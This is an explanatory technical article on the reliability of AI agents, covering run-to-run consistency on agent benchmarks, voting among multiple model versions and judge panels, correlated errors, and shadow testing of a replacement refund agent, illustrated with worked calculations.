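Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

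Accuracy probably explains some of this. A model with 20% accuracy has an outcome consistency of at least 0.36, because it fails most tasks most of the time. The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. A model that improves from 20% to 50% can therefore become less consistent simply because it no longer fails most of the time. High accuracy ensures reliability only near 100%. At 80%, a model can fall anywhere between the variable system and the fixed one, so reliability still has to be measured separately.

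**Technical faults.** Most models did almost as well with faults as without them, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully. Their test was probably much milder than the 20% suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault then reaches the agent in only

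0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

In a task with ten calls, the agent has a 19% chance of encountering at least one fault, compared with 89% without the built-in retries. 90% of the faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, which are all obvious when they occur. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that agents often miss plausible but wrong data.

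Rewording a task caused larger and more varied losses. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while an agent on the open web may start an entirely different search. Rewording also lowered performance on Gupta's benchmark.

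However, some rewordings changed the task. One question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version named both France and Paris, which removed most of the reasoning. Other rewordings may have made tasks harder by losing a detail. The only automatic filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe for the rewordings rejected very short texts. So some of the apparent sensitivity to wording could be an appropriate response to a different question.

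**Confidence and safety.** Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but all agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, or how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were somewhat helpful. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the error the online shop would worry about.

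The study used only one harness per benchmark, so its results describe combinations of model and harness. A harness that checks each refund amount before paying might change the ranking. With 26 airline tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points, and repeating the same tasks does little to reduce it. The safety results depend on the judgement of a single language model. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents may look more consistent at temperature zero than at the settings that give the best accuracy. Models with built-in reasoning did not offer that setting and ran with their defaults, so the comparison between models isn't entirely even.

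### Where the variation comes from in computer-use agents

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes the variation. They studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in office programs, browsers and file systems.

An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks in at least one of ten runs (pass@10), but about 36% in all ten (pass^10). It solved about 42% in some runs but not others, and never solved about 22%. Counting only the best of ten runs on each task therefore makes the agent look more than twice as capable as requiring all ten to succeed.

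The researchers considered three sources of variation: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and different plans. They changed one thing at a time and ran each task three times per setting:

| What changed | Model | pass^3 before | pass^3 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words switched off | Qwen3-VL 8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
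| Cosmetic changes to the screen | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions, plus a plan from earlier runs | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 42.4% |

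To remove randomness, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used software whose calculations do not depend on the batch. This improved results for two models and worsened them for the third, but the runs still differed. If they had been identical, pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, would have equalled the average success rate. Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of runs but solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three. The remaining differences presumably began outside the model, for instance with a window that opened slightly later. The experiment with cosmetic changes supports this explanation for Claude, which did significantly worse when those changes were made. GPT-5's smaller loss could be due to chance.

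*Ambiguous instructions* can make an agent choose a different reasonable interpretation on each run, while the benchmark's checker accepts only one. In one task, the agent had to add a researcher's entry from Google Scholar to a table. The clearer version of the instructions specified where to put the row, which columns to fill, and which of the available figures to use.

Clearer instructions raised pass^3 by 12 points for GPT-5 and by 6 for Claude, but they also raised average success. Dividing pass^3 by average success helps separate gains in consistency from gains in accuracy. This ratio rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. Kimi became somewhat more accurate, but its ratio stayed at about 70%, so it did not become more consistent.

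The researchers wrote the clearer instructions with access to the checker's code, which ordinary users don't have. But users often know what they want and could explain it if the agent made a mistake. In another experiment, a simulated user gave feedback after each failed attempt, with up to five retries. Pass^3 reached 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. When the agents learned only that they had failed, it was 55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%. Both versions need a way to recognise failure.

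*Different plans* can change the result even when the instructions are clear, because some ways of doing a task are more fragile than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, extracted a plan, and gave it to the agent for the next runs. Two rounds of this helped GPT-5 the most. Claude did worse after the first round and had nearly recovered after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's extracted plans were incomplete because it often works by writing code, whose effects are hard to see in screenshots. They also gave the method the outcome of each run, and a company would need an oracle to do the same.

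These experiments don't show which source of variation matters most, because the test of random word choice used smaller models than the other tests, and the plans were added to instructions that were already clearer. Still, unclear instructions are probably the best place for the shop to start. If its rules allow refunds for "damaged goods" without saying whether damaged packaging counts, the decision agent may approve a request in one run and refuse it in the next, and lowering the temperature won't clarify the rule.

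### When variation is useful

Variation between runs can be useful. Rabanser and colleagues mention a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. Variation also helps when someone can recognise a good result and select it. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can let an agent write a function five times and keep a version that passes. The two systems in the earlier example both average 80%, but with five runs and perfect selection, the variable one succeeds on 99.97% of tasks, while the fixed one does no better however often it runs.

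This depends on how good the selection is. Suppose the refund system repeats a decision until its checker accepts one, and the checker accepts every correct decision and 20% of wrong ones. For a case that the decision agent gets right 80% of the time, the share of accepted decisions that are correct is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95.2%.

More attempts cannot further raise the share of accepted decisions that are correct. For a hard case that the agent gets right 20% of the time, this share is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 55.6%, so almost half of the accepted decisions are wrong. pass@k describes what a user gets only if the selection makes no mistakes.

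The attempts must also have no effect until the system has selected one. A system can safely write five drafts of a function, but paying a refund on each of five attempts would give the customer too much money. The shop could let the decision agent produce several proposals and send only the selected one to the payment service.

Without a good checker, the shop can take the majority answer from five runs. For the variable system, this raises the share of correct results from 80% to 94%. Voting lowers accuracy on cases that the agent gets right less than half the time. If the agent gets a case right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The fixed system gains nothing from voting because its five runs always agree. Only runs from a different version could outvote its mistakes.

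## Running different versions side by side

A second version can expose or outvote a mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake, so the benefit of running versions side by side depends on how often they fail on the same cases. Versions can differ in their model, instructions, harness or programming language, but none of these differences guarantees that they will fail on different cases.

### Disagreement as an alarm or a vote

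The tester gives every version the same input and starting state, and no version has access to another's result. No version may pay a refund or change a record during the comparison, because the case would then already be settled when the next version ran. A program saves the results separately and compares them.

The tester first has to define when two results count as equal. Two refund decisions match if they approve the same amount. Two letters to a customer can mean the same thing in different words, and a language model that compares them will make mistakes of its own.

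When a question has only one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one version is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. The rate of disagreement therefore gives a minimum error rate. If three versions disagree in 27% of cases, at least one of the three answers is wrong in each of those cases, so the versions' average error rate is at least 9%. A disagreement doesn't prove an error when several answers are acceptable, such as a refund or a replacement for a broken kettle.

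The shop can treat a disagreement as an alarm and send the case to an employee, or it can let the versions vote. Two versions are enough for an alarm, but a majority vote needs at least three. Voting also requires assuming that the majority is correct when outputs differ, as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) explains in its description of N-version programming.

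### How a shared cause limits the vote

A majority of three is wrong when at least two versions fail. If each version of the decision agent fails in 10% of cases and the errors are independent, this happens in 2.8% of cases, the counterpart of the 97.2% calculated earlier. Now suppose that 2 of the 10 percentage points have a shared cause. The refund rules might be unclear about gift cards, which appear in 2% of requests, and all three versions misread them in the same way. In the other 98% of requests, each version fails independently with probability q = 0.08 / 0.98 = 8.2%. Each version still fails in 10% of cases overall, but the majority is now wrong in

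0.02 + 0.98 × (3q² × (1 − q) + q³) = 0.039, or 3.9%.

| Number of versions | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |

Adding versions lets voting correct more of the independent errors, but the error rate never falls below 2%, because every version fails in 2% of cases. Testing each version separately would not reveal this common-cause failure, because the average error rate is 10% with or without it.

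The shared cause also makes the versions agree more often. Disagreements fall from 27% to 22% of cases, which a team could mistake for an improvement, but cases where all three versions are wrong rise from 0.1% to 2.1%. When all three agree, they are wrong 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.14% if their errors were independent.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that voting has such a floor exactly when shared causes can push the group's accuracy below chance. If gift cards raised each version's error rate to 40% but the versions still erred independently on them, a vote among enough versions would get nearly all gift-card cases right. At an error rate of 60%, adding versions would make a wrong majority almost certain.

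### The effective number of votes

A tester rarely knows in advance what will cause different versions to fail together, but can measure how strongly their errors correlate. Let r be this correlation, averaged over pairs of versions. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the versions always fail on the same cases.

The share of versions that fail varies from case to case. If each version's errors have variance v, the variance of this share is (v / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r) for N correlated versions, and v / n for n independent ones. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of votes*:

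n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With a correlation of r = 0.25 between versions, three versions count as 2 independent votes and nine count as 3. As more versions are added, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/r, or 4 here. This limit holds if each added version correlates with the others as strongly as the existing ones do.

The formula compares the spread of the votes, so it doesn't directly give the majority's error rate. In the gift-card example, r is 0.18 and the ceiling is 5.4 votes. Five independent votes would give a wrong majority in 0.9% of cases, but the panel's true error rate can't fall below 2%. The effective number can therefore make a panel look more reliable than it is when a rare cause affects every member at once.

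### Knight and Leveson's experiment, repeated with coding agents

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write the same program, which uses a set of radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 random test cases and then ran on a million more. The versions failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they pointed out that they had tested only one aspect of N-version programming, the statistical independence of failures. Redundancy can still help when failures are not independent, though it helps less.

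In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and the languages Python, Rust and Pascal into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On each of the million inputs that followed, a program failed if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

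Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language did not help much, since in each language at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs.

Two shared faults could explain these results. Ron and colleagues don't say so, but their counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs share one fault that affects 419 inputs and two other programs share a second fault that affects 10 inputs.

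The main fault is that many programs calculated the circle passing through three points, when the specification asks whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle contains them, with the longest side as its diameter. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like an ordinary mistake that many models make. They also found a real ambiguity. The specification allows two mathematically equivalent ways of calculating an angle, but the prescribed comparison, which tolerates small differences, sometimes treats their results differently.

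Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for triples, and the share that never failed rose from 56% to 68%. They call this the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful.

Much of the fall in the mean is due to one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Two better programs can always outvote it. Without that program, the mean would fall only from about 173 to about 123.

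Most of the failure-free triples also didn't need voting to correct anything serious. If at least two programs in a triple never fail, the majority can't fail either. The number of such triples is

C(27, 3) + C(27, 2) × 21 = 2,925 + 7,371 = 10,296,

which is 87% of the 11,844 failure-free triples. In the other 1,548, at least two of the three programs had faults, but they failed on different inputs, so the vote removed all failures.

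The same programs give stronger evidence for using disagreement as an alarm. If 18 programs share the circle fault, at least two members of a triple have it in 31% of triples, and the vote gives the wrong answer. All three members have it in only 4.7% of triples. In the other 26%, the vote is wrong but one program disagrees, so a developer who investigated the disagreement could repair the fault.

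The developer would need many inputs to notice it. With 419 affected inputs in a million, 200 random tests have only an 8% chance of including one, which explains how 18 faulty programs could pass the acceptance tests. With 10,000 inputs, the chance is 98%. Comparing the programs' outputs on 10,000 inputs takes only computing time, because nobody needs to know the correct answers, so this may be the best use of cheap extra versions.

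The experiment covers only one specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it or discussions of it in training. Each configuration produced only one program, and a second attempt might have had different faults. Ron and colleagues also did not test failures in the programs' environment, such as lost connections.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three kinds of instructions. The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty because programs that all pass or all fail show little about independence. They also excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

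A program counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a majority of three and 0.91 for a majority of five. To put this in perspective, Nogueira and colleagues divided the gain by the gain that independent errors would have given:

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
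|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped more than changing the language. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, even when the new instructions asked for unconventional solutions. A team that runs one model with three differently worded instructions should therefore expect little protection.

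The shares of the possible gain are probably more dependable than the reliability levels. Only about 68% of the admitted programs passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with an average reliability of 0.88. Perhaps the voting analysis left out some of the harder tests.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. These programs determined whether cells in a grid were connected from overall figures such as the size of the grid, without using the cells' positions. A tester who compares only which tests each version fails can therefore underestimate how much the versions have in common.

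### Whether better models fail more alike

If better models made increasingly different mistakes, voting would become more useful over time. The evidence on this is mixed.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

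Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite tendency. The failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models.

The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the answers matched. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, either of which would increase agreement.

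Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that two programs both failed and measured how far that count exceeded chance, in standard deviations. This score depends on how many tests each program fails. If a strong program fails one test out of ten and a weak program fails that test and four others, their score is only 1. Two programs that fail the same five tests out of ten get a score of 3. Strong models therefore appear more independent partly because they fail fewer tests.

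The score also depends on the number of tests. The average was 2.04 with ten ordinary tests per problem and 3.39 with about 20 edge cases (such as the largest permitted input) per problem. Given those test counts, the averages correspond to correlations of about 0.7 and slightly under 0.8. Edge cases may make failures more alike, but by much less than the two scores suggest.

Neither study settles whether newer models are becoming more or less independent, but both found that models from different companies share far more errors than chance would produce. Having different suppliers is therefore not enough to show that models are independent.

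Kim and colleagues also showed that using one model's answers as the oracle for another distorts the scores. The judging model marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong when its own answers are wrong.

### Panels of judges

Testers often use several models as a panel to judge other systems' outputs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on four sets of 1,000 items. In the first two sets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third they chose the better of two explanations, and in the fourth the better of two responses to a request.

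| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choice of explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choice of response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the first set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

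9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

The ceiling is 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, for any number of similar judges. Five judges already reach 1.96 votes on average.

Agreement among the judges was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. On the first set, all nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but gave differing answers, so disagreement doesn't guarantee that any of the judges is right.

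Some of the "errors" are debatable. For the first three sets, the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Such disagreement probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The fourth set, where the correct answers did not depend on such a poll, had the lowest effective number of votes.

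Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and a panel with only the best judge from each company was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. Giving more weight to accurate judges helped little. The best of the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges. A less stable method closed 21% on one task but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

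Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models checked facts, mathematical solutions and short programs, and judged whether answers repeated common misconceptions. Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all the models share. The hidden scores of freely available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between their errors, which is close to Kohli's figure.

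When the number of equally accurate judges grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation of the hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 14%. An unlimited number of judges would therefore remove less than a third of one judge's 20% error rate.

Repeated votes from a single model were nearly identical, with a median hidden correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes brought almost no improvement. This fits the earlier point that repeating a run cannot correct mistakes the system makes every time.

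Li and Hai also examined how many approvals a panel should require. If a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, a simple majority may be too lenient. They chose the threshold that minimised expected losses, first assuming that errors were independent and then using the measured correlations between them. The loss was 60.25 units with a simple majority, 52.50 with the threshold that assumed independence, and 50.77 with the one based on measured correlations.

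Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the costs. A shop that loses more from unjustified refunds than from refusals it can later reverse could require all three decision agents to approve. But in the gift-card example, this rule would let through far more wrong approvals than if the agents' errors were independent, because all three make that mistake together.

### A checker with the same blind spots

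Correlated errors also weaken systems in which one part produces a result and another checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed for N-version programs. For a case x, let b(x) be the probability that the first part makes an error and t(x) the probability that the checker misses it. If nothing besides the case itself links the two parts, the probability that an error escapes is

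average of b(x) × average of t(x) + covariance of b(x) and t(x).

The covariance is positive if both parts find the same cases difficult. In the refund system, 14.5% of decisions are wrong and the checker misses 20% of errors, so independence gives 2.9%. Suppose that 10% of orders have split deliveries, which both parts find hard:

| | Share of orders | Wrong decisions | Errors the checker misses |
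|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| Split deliveries | 10% | 55% | 65% |

The averages are still 14.5% and 20%, but the share of undetected errors is now

0.9 × 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.049, or 4.9%.

In 1,000 requests, about 49 wrong decisions would reach customers, compared with the 29 in the original calculation.

To measure this effect, Ghanem has the tester plant errors independently of the decision agent, then compare the share of them the checker misses with the share of the agent's own errors it misses. In the example, the checker would miss 20% of errors planted evenly across all orders but 34% of the agent's own, a ratio of 1.7. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

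The ratio can also fall below 1. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that two methods with different weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a short program that compares each refund with the purchase price would stop every refund above that price, including those a language model tends to overlook. It catches only the errors it was written for, and it can't help if the shop's rules are wrong.

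Ghanem expects models that write, defend and attack software to fail together if they have similar training, but acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

### Redundancy or one better version

The main practical objection to running several versions used to be the cost of writing them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have greatly reduced this cost for programs. Ordinary programs are also cheap to run, but if each version is an agent that calls a model, three versions cost about three times as much per request as one.

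For that money, a shop could often run one better version instead. In the gift-card example, three versions that each fail in 10% of cases have a majority that fails in 3.9%, so a single version with half the error rate, 5%, would still do worse than the majority. If the versions' errors were independent, the majority would fail in only 2.8% of cases. The more the errors overlap, the less a single version has to improve to beat the majority.

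In the experiments, the best single version often beat the combined versions. Nogueira and colleagues' strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 when voting, while the better of the two reached 0.98 alone. Kohli's best judge beat the panel on three tasks and was practically level with it on the fourth. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the 11 admitted programs written by OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any of the million inputs.

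Adding weaker versions can even make a system less reliable than its best version alone. Suppose one decision agent fails in 2% of cases and two others each fail in 10%. If all errors are independent, a majority vote fails in 1.4% of cases, a slight improvement. But if the two weaker agents share the gift-card problem, the vote fails in 2.9%, because they can outvote the better agent when they both make that mistake.

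These comparisons somewhat favour the single version, because the researchers could identify the best one only after checking all the answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on Kohli's first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a team that chose its judge using the first set would not necessarily have had the best one for the second. The panel beat the average judge on the first set by about 4.5 points. Similarly, the 200 acceptance tests did not expose the faults in the program that later failed on 10,469 inputs, and a vote would have protected a team that happened to choose that program.

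Redundancy is therefore most valuable when the shop can't tell which version is best, or when one bad choice would have serious consequences. If it has an oracle and enough test cases, it should first find the best single version and then check whether adding others improves on it. Nogueira and colleagues give much the same advice. The answer may change with new models, and all these experiments used models older than the strongest available in autumn 2026.

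The shop can also let its best version make every decision and use a second one only to flag cases for review. Suppose the main agent fails in 2% of cases and the second in 10%, and each decision is either an approval or a refusal. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 116 of 1,000 cases, and an employee who reviews these would find 18 of the main agent's 20 errors. If the second agent instead repeats half of the main agent's errors, the employee reviews 100 cases and finds only 10 of the 20. The weaker agent can never overrule the better one, but an employee has to review about 100 of every 1,000 requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how much an unjustified refund costs compared with a few minutes of an employee's time.

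## Running a new system beside the one in use

A second version may also be meant to replace the first. Suppose the shop has built a new refund system and wants to see how it handles real requests before letting it pay out any money. The shop can find out through shadow operation, in which both systems decide the same live requests but only the old system's decisions reach customers. Hospitals test medical AI this way and usually call it a *silent trial*. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" among the other names for such a trial.

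### From the copied request to the release

The shop first copies each live request to the new system, which needs the same data that the old one had. If the old system pays a refund and the new one looks up the order five seconds later, the new one finds a refund on record and does not issue another, so the test itself causes the two systems to disagree. The shop can avoid this by letting both systems read from a frozen copy of the data, or by replaying the old system's recorded replies to the new one, much as Mazumder and Lia did between clean and faulted runs.

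Next, the shop blocks every action the new system could take outside itself, including payments, emails, changes to records and cases sent to employees. Code catches each of these calls, logs it and returns an answer. Calls that only read data can go through, but a second system roughly doubles the number of queries. If the database limits queries, the new system can slow down the one that customers depend on. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing that affects neither patient care nor the institution's operations, and extra load can easily break the second condition.

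The log shows what the new system would have done, and a program matches each entry with the old system's decision on the same request. The program should also count the requests for which the new system produced nothing. Otherwise, a system that crashes on difficult requests would look good because it would be judged only on the others.

Someone then has to judge the disagreements, preferably without knowing which system made which decision. Suppose 1,000 requests turn out like this, before any checking:

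| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Both systems right | 825 |
| Only the old system right | 30 |
| Only the new system right | 75 |
| Both wrong, with different decisions | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same decision | 60 |

The old system is right in 855 cases, as before, and the new one in 900. They disagree in 115. Judging those 115 is enough to find that the new system gets 45 more requests right, because wherever the two agree, they are both right or both wrong. But the disagreements alone don't show how often either system is right, since the 885 agreements include 60 shared errors. The shop should therefore also judge a random sample of agreements. A sample of 100 would contain about seven of these errors.

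Finally, the shop decides whether to release the new system, using rules it set before seeing the results. A net gain of 45 correct decisions may not justify the release if the 30 new errors include several large payments to people who weren't entitled to them.

### Why the old system is a poor oracle

If the shop treated the old system's decisions as correct, it would save the work of judging but count all 75 improvements in the example as errors. The new system would score 88.5%, although it is right in 90% of cases, and an exact copy of the old system would score 100%.

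The old system may also make different decisions when given the same case twice. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a company that wanted to replace the model in a working agent with a smaller one trained on the agent's recorded decisions. The developers replayed the recorded decisions and measured how often the smaller model agreed with them. For comparison, they measured how often the original model reproduced its own decisions on 150 randomly chosen cases. They also required a human evaluation in which the evaluators did not know which model had produced each answer.

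The human evaluation is necessary because self-agreement is an ambiguous reference. Suppose the old system gives its usual answer to each request 80% of the time and the opposite answer 20% of the time. Two of its runs agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A new system that always gives the usual answer agrees with the old one in 80% of cases, which is more often than the old system agrees with itself. A new system that always gives the opposite answer on a fifth of requests agrees in

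0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases,

exactly like a perfect copy. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish a faithful replacement from one that consistently decides every fifth request differently.

The actual outcome is a better standard to test against, as long as the decision doesn't influence it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. The hospital ran the model on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, hid the predictions from the doctors, and compared them with the actual stays. Because the predictions were hidden, they couldn't change how long the children stayed. Once staff can see the predictions, they may plan discharges around them, so the accuracy measured in the test may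 not carry over to normal use.

Another option is to judge both systems against a separate standard. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* did this with past records of 493 hospital admissions. The language model's choices matched predefined prescribing rules better than the doctors' choices did. The researchers explicitly do not conclude that the model prescribes better, because they measured no patient outcomes. The doctors may also have had good reasons, not shown in the records, for breaking a rule.

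### Limited release and randomised comparison

In a *limited release*, the new system actually handles a small share of cases. In a *randomised comparison*, each case goes to one of the two systems at random.

| | Shadow operation | Limited release | Randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new system act? | No | Yes, in a small share of cases | Yes, in the cases that chance gives it |
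| What does the tester compare? | Two decisions on the same case | Results in the released share with results elsewhere | Average results of two similar groups |
| What remains unknown? | How people react to the new decisions | Whether the released cases were easier or harder than the rest | What the other system would have done in the same case |

Shadow operation needs fewer cases than a randomised comparison because both systems decide each one. In the example above, the variance of the difference per request is (0.075 + 0.030) − 0.045² = 0.103. Randomly assigning half of the requests to each system would raise it to 2 × (0.855 × 0.145 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.428, so measuring the 4.5-point difference equally well would take about four times as many requests. Someone would also have to judge every decision, because there would be no disagreements to pick out.

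Only a test in which the new system acts can show what its decisions lead to. A customer who receives a refusal might accept it, complain, or submit the request again with a different story. *TRIAGE* makes the same distinction for medical AI. A silent trial can show that a model's accuracy is declining, but researchers have to show doctors its output to learn whether it changes their decisions, overloads them with alarms, or leads them to trust it too much.

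Most teams will want to run these tests in sequence. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow operation for high-risk uses, and limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance for features that directly influence what users do. For refunds, one criterion could be a maximum number of unjustified payments per week.

### After the first different step

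Shadow operation works best when a system makes one decision per case. An agent that takes many steps changes the situation as it works, but during shadow operation only the old system's steps change it. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle. The old system asks for a photo, while the new one would have asked when the damage occurred. The customer sends a photo, and the conversation continues from there, so the tester can't fairly compare the two systems' later steps.

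Not every difference causes this problem. If the new system reads the delivery record before the order record and the old one does the reverse, both end up with the same information. The runs diverge when one system makes a change or asks a question that the other doesn't. The three-part refund chain suits shadow operation because it only reads data until it reaches its final decision. A version that negotiates with customers would be much harder to test this way.

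Suppose the new system has a 10% chance at each step of acting differently from the old one in a way that matters. It then matches the old system through all of the first ten steps in 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), and through 50 steps in only 0.5%. On average, the two systems face the same situation for about 6.5 of the first ten steps. That overlap may be enough for many agents now in use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of the agents studied take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

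The runs in which the two systems don't diverge are also an unrepresentative sample. They are probably mostly routine cases, which either system would handle adequately. If a team reports results only for these runs, it leaves out the cases where replacing the system makes a difference.

Shadow operation can also miss delayed errors. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. If the new system makes such a mistake there, the comparison ends at step 7 and the damage never appears. The log shows only that the new system chose a different step from the old one, and that step may look reasonable.

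### Ways to continue the comparison

**Simulated replies** let the new system finish the case. A language model can play the customer, and a substitute for the payment service can report that the money has been sent. The result then depends partly on the simulation. A simulated customer may answer more clearly and patiently than a real one, and if the substitute payment service always reports success, the run doesn't test how the new system handles a lost confirmation.

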